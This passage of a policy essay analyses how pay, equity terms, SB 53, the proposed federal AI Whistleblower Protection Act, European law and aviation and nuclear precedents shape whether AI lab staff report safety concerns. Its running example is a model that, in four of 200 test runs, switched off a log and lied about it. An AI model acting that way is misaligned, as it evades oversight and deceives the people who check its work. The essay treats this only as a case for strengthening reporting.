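Paying evaluators in cash helps only the people whose pay a lab is willing to change. Other measures can reduce what an employee loses by speaking up, reward her for it, or make managers more likely to act on what she says. In the earlier example, an engineer had $5 million in shares, of which $3 million was unvested. Speaking up raised her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, and there was a 20% chance that her managers would act on her concern. The table shows the effect of changing these conditions one at a time.

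| Change | Value she must place on a successful warning before she speaks |
|---|---|
| None | $1.75 million |
| She has $1.5 million unvested instead of $3 million | $1 million |
| She receives $100,000 for reporting | $1.25 million |
| Her managers have a 40% chance of heeding her | $1 million |

Doubling the chance that managers listen helps her as much as halving the stock she could forfeit.

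### Vesting and exit terms

A company can reduce the loss without waiting for a law. OpenAI's removal of its vesting cliff protects people in their first months, but an engineer in her second year can still have millions unvested. Smaller annual grants would leave her with less to lose. Suppose a company replaces a $6 million grant that vests over four years with a $1.5 million grant each year that vests monthly within the year. An engineer who loses her job after six months would then forfeit $750,000 instead of $5.25 million. But her managers would decide on a new grant every year, which would give them more chances to punish her quietly with a small one.

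A contract could make all of an engineer's stock vest at once if the company dismisses her soon after she reports a safety concern, unless an outside arbitrator finds serious misconduct. This would remove most of what she would lose if dismissed. However, an engineer who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a weak report to keep the stock.

Vested equity needs a different kind of protection, because a company that cannot cancel it may still control when people can sell it, as OpenAI did. Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A contract would help by guaranteeing former employees the same chance to sell as current staff, whatever they have said about the company. At a listed company such as Anthropic, people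 can sell on the stock market once any restrictions end.

Making exit agreements unenforceable is not enough if employees don't know they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when no court would uphold them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addresses this problem with Rule 21F-17, which makes it illegal for a company to impose an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC, even if nobody stays silent because of it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC about breaches of securities law, so it gives little help to an engineer worried about a dangerous model.

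### California's SB 53

California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects anyone who works for a developer of the most powerful models when they report a breach of the law, including SB 53. It also protects a smaller group, "covered employees", when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

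This definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and courts may have to decide which, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law leaves out contractors, although labs often use them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law covers.

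A risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that nobody can calculate such numbers reliably for a new technology.

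The engineer with four bad runs in 200 is testing a model, so she is probably a covered employee. The model switched off a log and lied about it, which looks like an attempt to escape control. But she needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic, and four runs hardly establish that. She may do better to rely on her company's published safety framework, which SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow. If the company has committed in its framework to investigate such results before a launch and her managers don't, she can report a breach of the law without predicting how many people might die.

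If her employer then fires her, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. These rules matter because employers usually give another reason for the firing. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies.

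If an engineer sues under SB 53 after being dismissed for raising a safety concern, the court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues. It can also make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so her lawsuit is a greater threat to a large lab than the state's fine.

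SB 53 also forbids developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from reporting these matters to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers. The law doesn't protect an engineer who goes to a journalist.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reported a monthly update and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. This makes it harder for a launch manager to suppress a warning, but an engineer who reports a fault a week before launch might not get her first update until three weeks after the launch.

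### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect more people, including contractors and former employees, and cover smaller dangers. It would protect reports of any breach of federal law involving AI, and of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could report to regulators, members of Congress or their own managers. No contract could waive these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration.

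Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests that such a law would have covered concerns about OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o. That may be optimistic, because the bill does not mention rushed tests or broken internal rules. To be protected, an employee would have to reasonably believe that, by rushing, OpenAI had failed to respond properly to a substantial danger.

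AIWI and a research centre warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) that the word "appropriately" could also let an employer point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection. They want Congress to delete the phrase. They also want to protect people on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

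The bill was still a proposal in autumn 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). If the protections do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

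### Protections in Europe

European law already protects some AI staff more broadly. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, former employees and, as LawAI notes, family members, who matter in AI because both partners in a couple often work in the industry. If an employer penalises someone who has reported a breach, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive also protects people who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

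The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who thinks a company has ignored such a risk can often report it as a breach. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has its own channel for reports. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but European law would be unlikely to protect her job.

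British law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure reveals a danger to someone's health or safety and is in the public interest. Workers don't need to identify a legal breach, and the danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of people. Compensation for dismissal over such a disclosure has no upper limit, so it can in principle include lost stock.

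### Can a court replace lost stock?

The federal bill offers reinstatement, double back pay and other damages, but does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues write that US courts disagree about how to treat unvested stock. Some courts have let employees recover it as damages, while a recent decision, *Shah v. Skillz*, held that stock options are not wages.

An award of double back pay is much larger if the court counts stock as well as salary. Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $300,000 and has $3 million of stock vesting evenly over three years. Her employer fires her for reporting a fault, and she wins her case two years later without having found other work. She has lost $600,000 in salary and $2 million in stock. If the court counts only her salary, she receives $1.2 million, which is $1.4 million less than she lost. If it also counts the stock, she receives $5.2 million.

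She has to decide whether to report before she knows if she would win. With a 40% chance of winning, her expected award is $480,000 on the narrow reading and about $2.1 million on the generous one, compared with a loss of $2.6 million. Double pay covers her loss on average only if she has at least an even chance of winning.

The court would also have to decide how to value the stock. A share price can triple in a year, as Anthropic's roughly did in 2026, and a payment based on the price when she was fired would then replace only a third of what she lost. Letting the original stock vest would avoid this. Gitau and colleagues recommend including equity in the bill's definition of back pay, and suggest that accelerated vesting could also encourage reports. This would help most with senior staff, who often know the most about a model and have the most stock to lose.

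Even a generous remedy comes late. AIWI's grants for whistleblowers' legal defence can reduce the cost of waiting for it, but they do not replace several million dollars in shares.

### Rewards for reporting

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. A 20% award on a $50 million penalty is $10 million, enough to outweigh the loss of $3 million in unvested stock.

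Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, provide the best-known evidence that financial rewards for whistleblowers matter. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed about 17% of them. Employees exposed 41% of cases in healthcare, where people who reveal fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Most of the employees whose names became public lost their jobs or saw their duties change significantly, harm that a reward could help offset.

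Healthcare may differ in other ways, since false bills leave a paper trail that many employees can see. The study also includes only frauds that somebody exposed. But the gap is large and suggests that money can lead employees to disclose information they would otherwise keep to themselves.

An award set as a percentage of a fine pays nothing if the lab is not fined, and a lab can release a dangerous model without breaking any law. The federal bill offers no awards. National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress usually creates awards along with industry-wide standards, which AI does not yet have. If California paid 30% of the largest fine for a single breach of SB 53, the engineer would get $300,000. With a 20% chance of success, her expected award would be $60,000, much less than the $300,000 she expects to lose from possible dismissal.

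The SEC's whistleblower awards could still apply if a lab misled its investors about safety, which has become more relevant now that Anthropic and SpaceX sell shares to the public. But the engineer would need evidence that the lab made a false statement to investors, and her four bad runs show only that a model misbehaved.

An independent fund could pay a fixed sum for reporting any fault that outside experts then confirmed, whether or not it broke a law. Awards set as a percentage of the fine can make it profitable to wait while the harm and the likely fine grow, and a fixed sum would avoid this. The SEC, which pays percentage awards, reduces them for unreasonable delay.

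### Confidential reports in aviation

Since the 1970s, pilots have had a way to report hazards at little risk to themselves. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning had not spread beyond their company.

The FAA wanted pilots to report safety problems, but they were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, therefore took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

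NASA now receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, which shows that people will use a channel they trust. It issues alerts about hazards such as confusing charts or runway markings. The number of crashes this has prevented is unknown, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Report counts also don't measure how common a hazard is, since nobody knows how many people kept quiet.

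A similar body for AI could collect reports from several labs and notice when the same fault appeared at each. But anonymity would be harder to protect. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, but perhaps ten people know about the engineer's four bad runs, so her manager could guess who had reported them. A waiver from a regulator would not help her either, because she fears a penalty from her employer.

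AIWI runs a smaller service, the Third Opinion platform, that could help her earlier. Insiders can use it to ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information, according to Gitau and colleagues. The engineer could ask whether four failures in 200 runs deserve another week of tests, and then go to her manager with a better argument.

### Authority to stop work

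An employee who can stop the work herself does not have to persuade anyone first. At Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot fix the problem in time. Most pulls cause little disruption, so workers can use the cord routinely.

Since 2013, US regulators have required offshore oil companies to give all their workers the authority to stop dangerous work. The Deepwater Horizon's crew already had this authority in 2010, but nobody used it when the pressure readings conflicted. Workers with this authority are still unlikely to use it if they have convinced themselves that the well is safe or expect to get in trouble for stopping work.

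An AI lab could let any engineer delay a launch by two days while someone outside the team reviewed her evidence. Managers would have good reason to fear misuse, because if 100 engineers each used this right once a year, and never at the same time, they could delay launches by a total of 200 days. The lab could limit each engineer to one delay per launch and end the delay early if the reviewer found nothing, but it would have to promise not to count honest false alarms against the engineers who raised them.

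### Nuclear rules on raising concerns

US nuclear regulators consider it a safety problem in itself when a workforce is afraid to speak up. Federal law lets nuclear workers complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can penalise the company. The commission's rules also forbid any agreement about pay or employment that would discourage a worker from raising a safety concern. A similar rule for AI would have prohibited OpenAI's old exit terms.

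The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's greatest advantage is that it can keep a plant closed. In 1996, after engineers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had complained of retaliation, it ordered the owner to accept outside oversight of how managers handled employees' concerns. The plant's reactors were already shut down and needed the Commission's permission to restart, so the owner lost money every day until it satisfied the Commission. No AI regulator in the United States has a comparable power to block a model's release because employees are afraid to raise concerns.

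The rules that protect people who speak up have not prevented every failure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining. The company's own investigation found that managers had put production ahead of safety. The protections had existed for years, but they could not make managers look for the leak or act on signs of it.

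### The EU code on culture and incentives

Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should promote a healthy risk culture. Its safety chapter gives examples of how to do this, several of which directly concern pay and silence. Companies can set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and can give the staff who assess risks enough independence to judge them without bias. They can also survey staff anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, and check that managers act on internal reports.

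Another example is refraining from retaliation against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks. The code counts negative evaluations and a hostile work environment as retaliation, as well as dismissal. This broad definition is useful because AIWI's survey respondent expected subtle consequences more than open punishment.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The code presents these measures as examples, so a company could publish its whistleblower policy every year and still pay launch bonuses to the people who test its models. The AI Office would need to see bonus rules and survey results, as well as policies, to find out whether the code has changed anything.

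### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company, equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI made a similar promise that month.

An outside evaluator with no stock in the lab can report a fault without risking a bonus or promotion there. She could also find the four bad runs in the test records herself, and the engineer would then only have to answer her questions.

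The evaluators' presence also makes silence riskier. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they find the result and, if they do, a 50% chance that the lab fires anyone who hid it. An engineer with $3 million unvested then has an expected loss of $450,000 if she keeps quiet, compared with $300,000 if she speaks up and risks being fired for it. Silence carries this added risk only if the lab treats concealment as serious misconduct.

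But the evaluators depend on the company for access. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it, and an evaluation group that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Sayidali and colleagues warn that labs can cut off researchers who find something inconvenient. The federal bill wouldn't protect many evaluators, because it covers only people the company pays. Gitau and colleagues propose extending it to anyone with access to a non-public model under a written agreement.

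Evaluators also need insiders to help them know where to look. OpenAI dismissed the person who was its technical contact for an outside investigation, which may make the next contact share less.

### The White House accord and subpoenas

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed an agreement with President Trump called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the company leaders promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to empower an internal team to check that these controls work.

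Such a team could give the engineer someone to approach outside her launch group. But its members would still be employees, and any with unvested stock would face much the same choice as she does. The accord is also voluntary. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

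Government investigators can demand records even if no one inside a lab volunteers them. In October the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More demands are likely after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers' plans to investigate technology firms, including AI companies.

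A subpoena for test records could uncover the four bad runs even if the engineer had said nothing. But it would probably arrive long after the launch, and investigators have to know which records to ask for. They could also call her to testify, and the federal bill would protect her if she answered Congress's questions about a danger the bill covers. She might find testifying easier than coming forward alone, because refusing to answer would also be risky.
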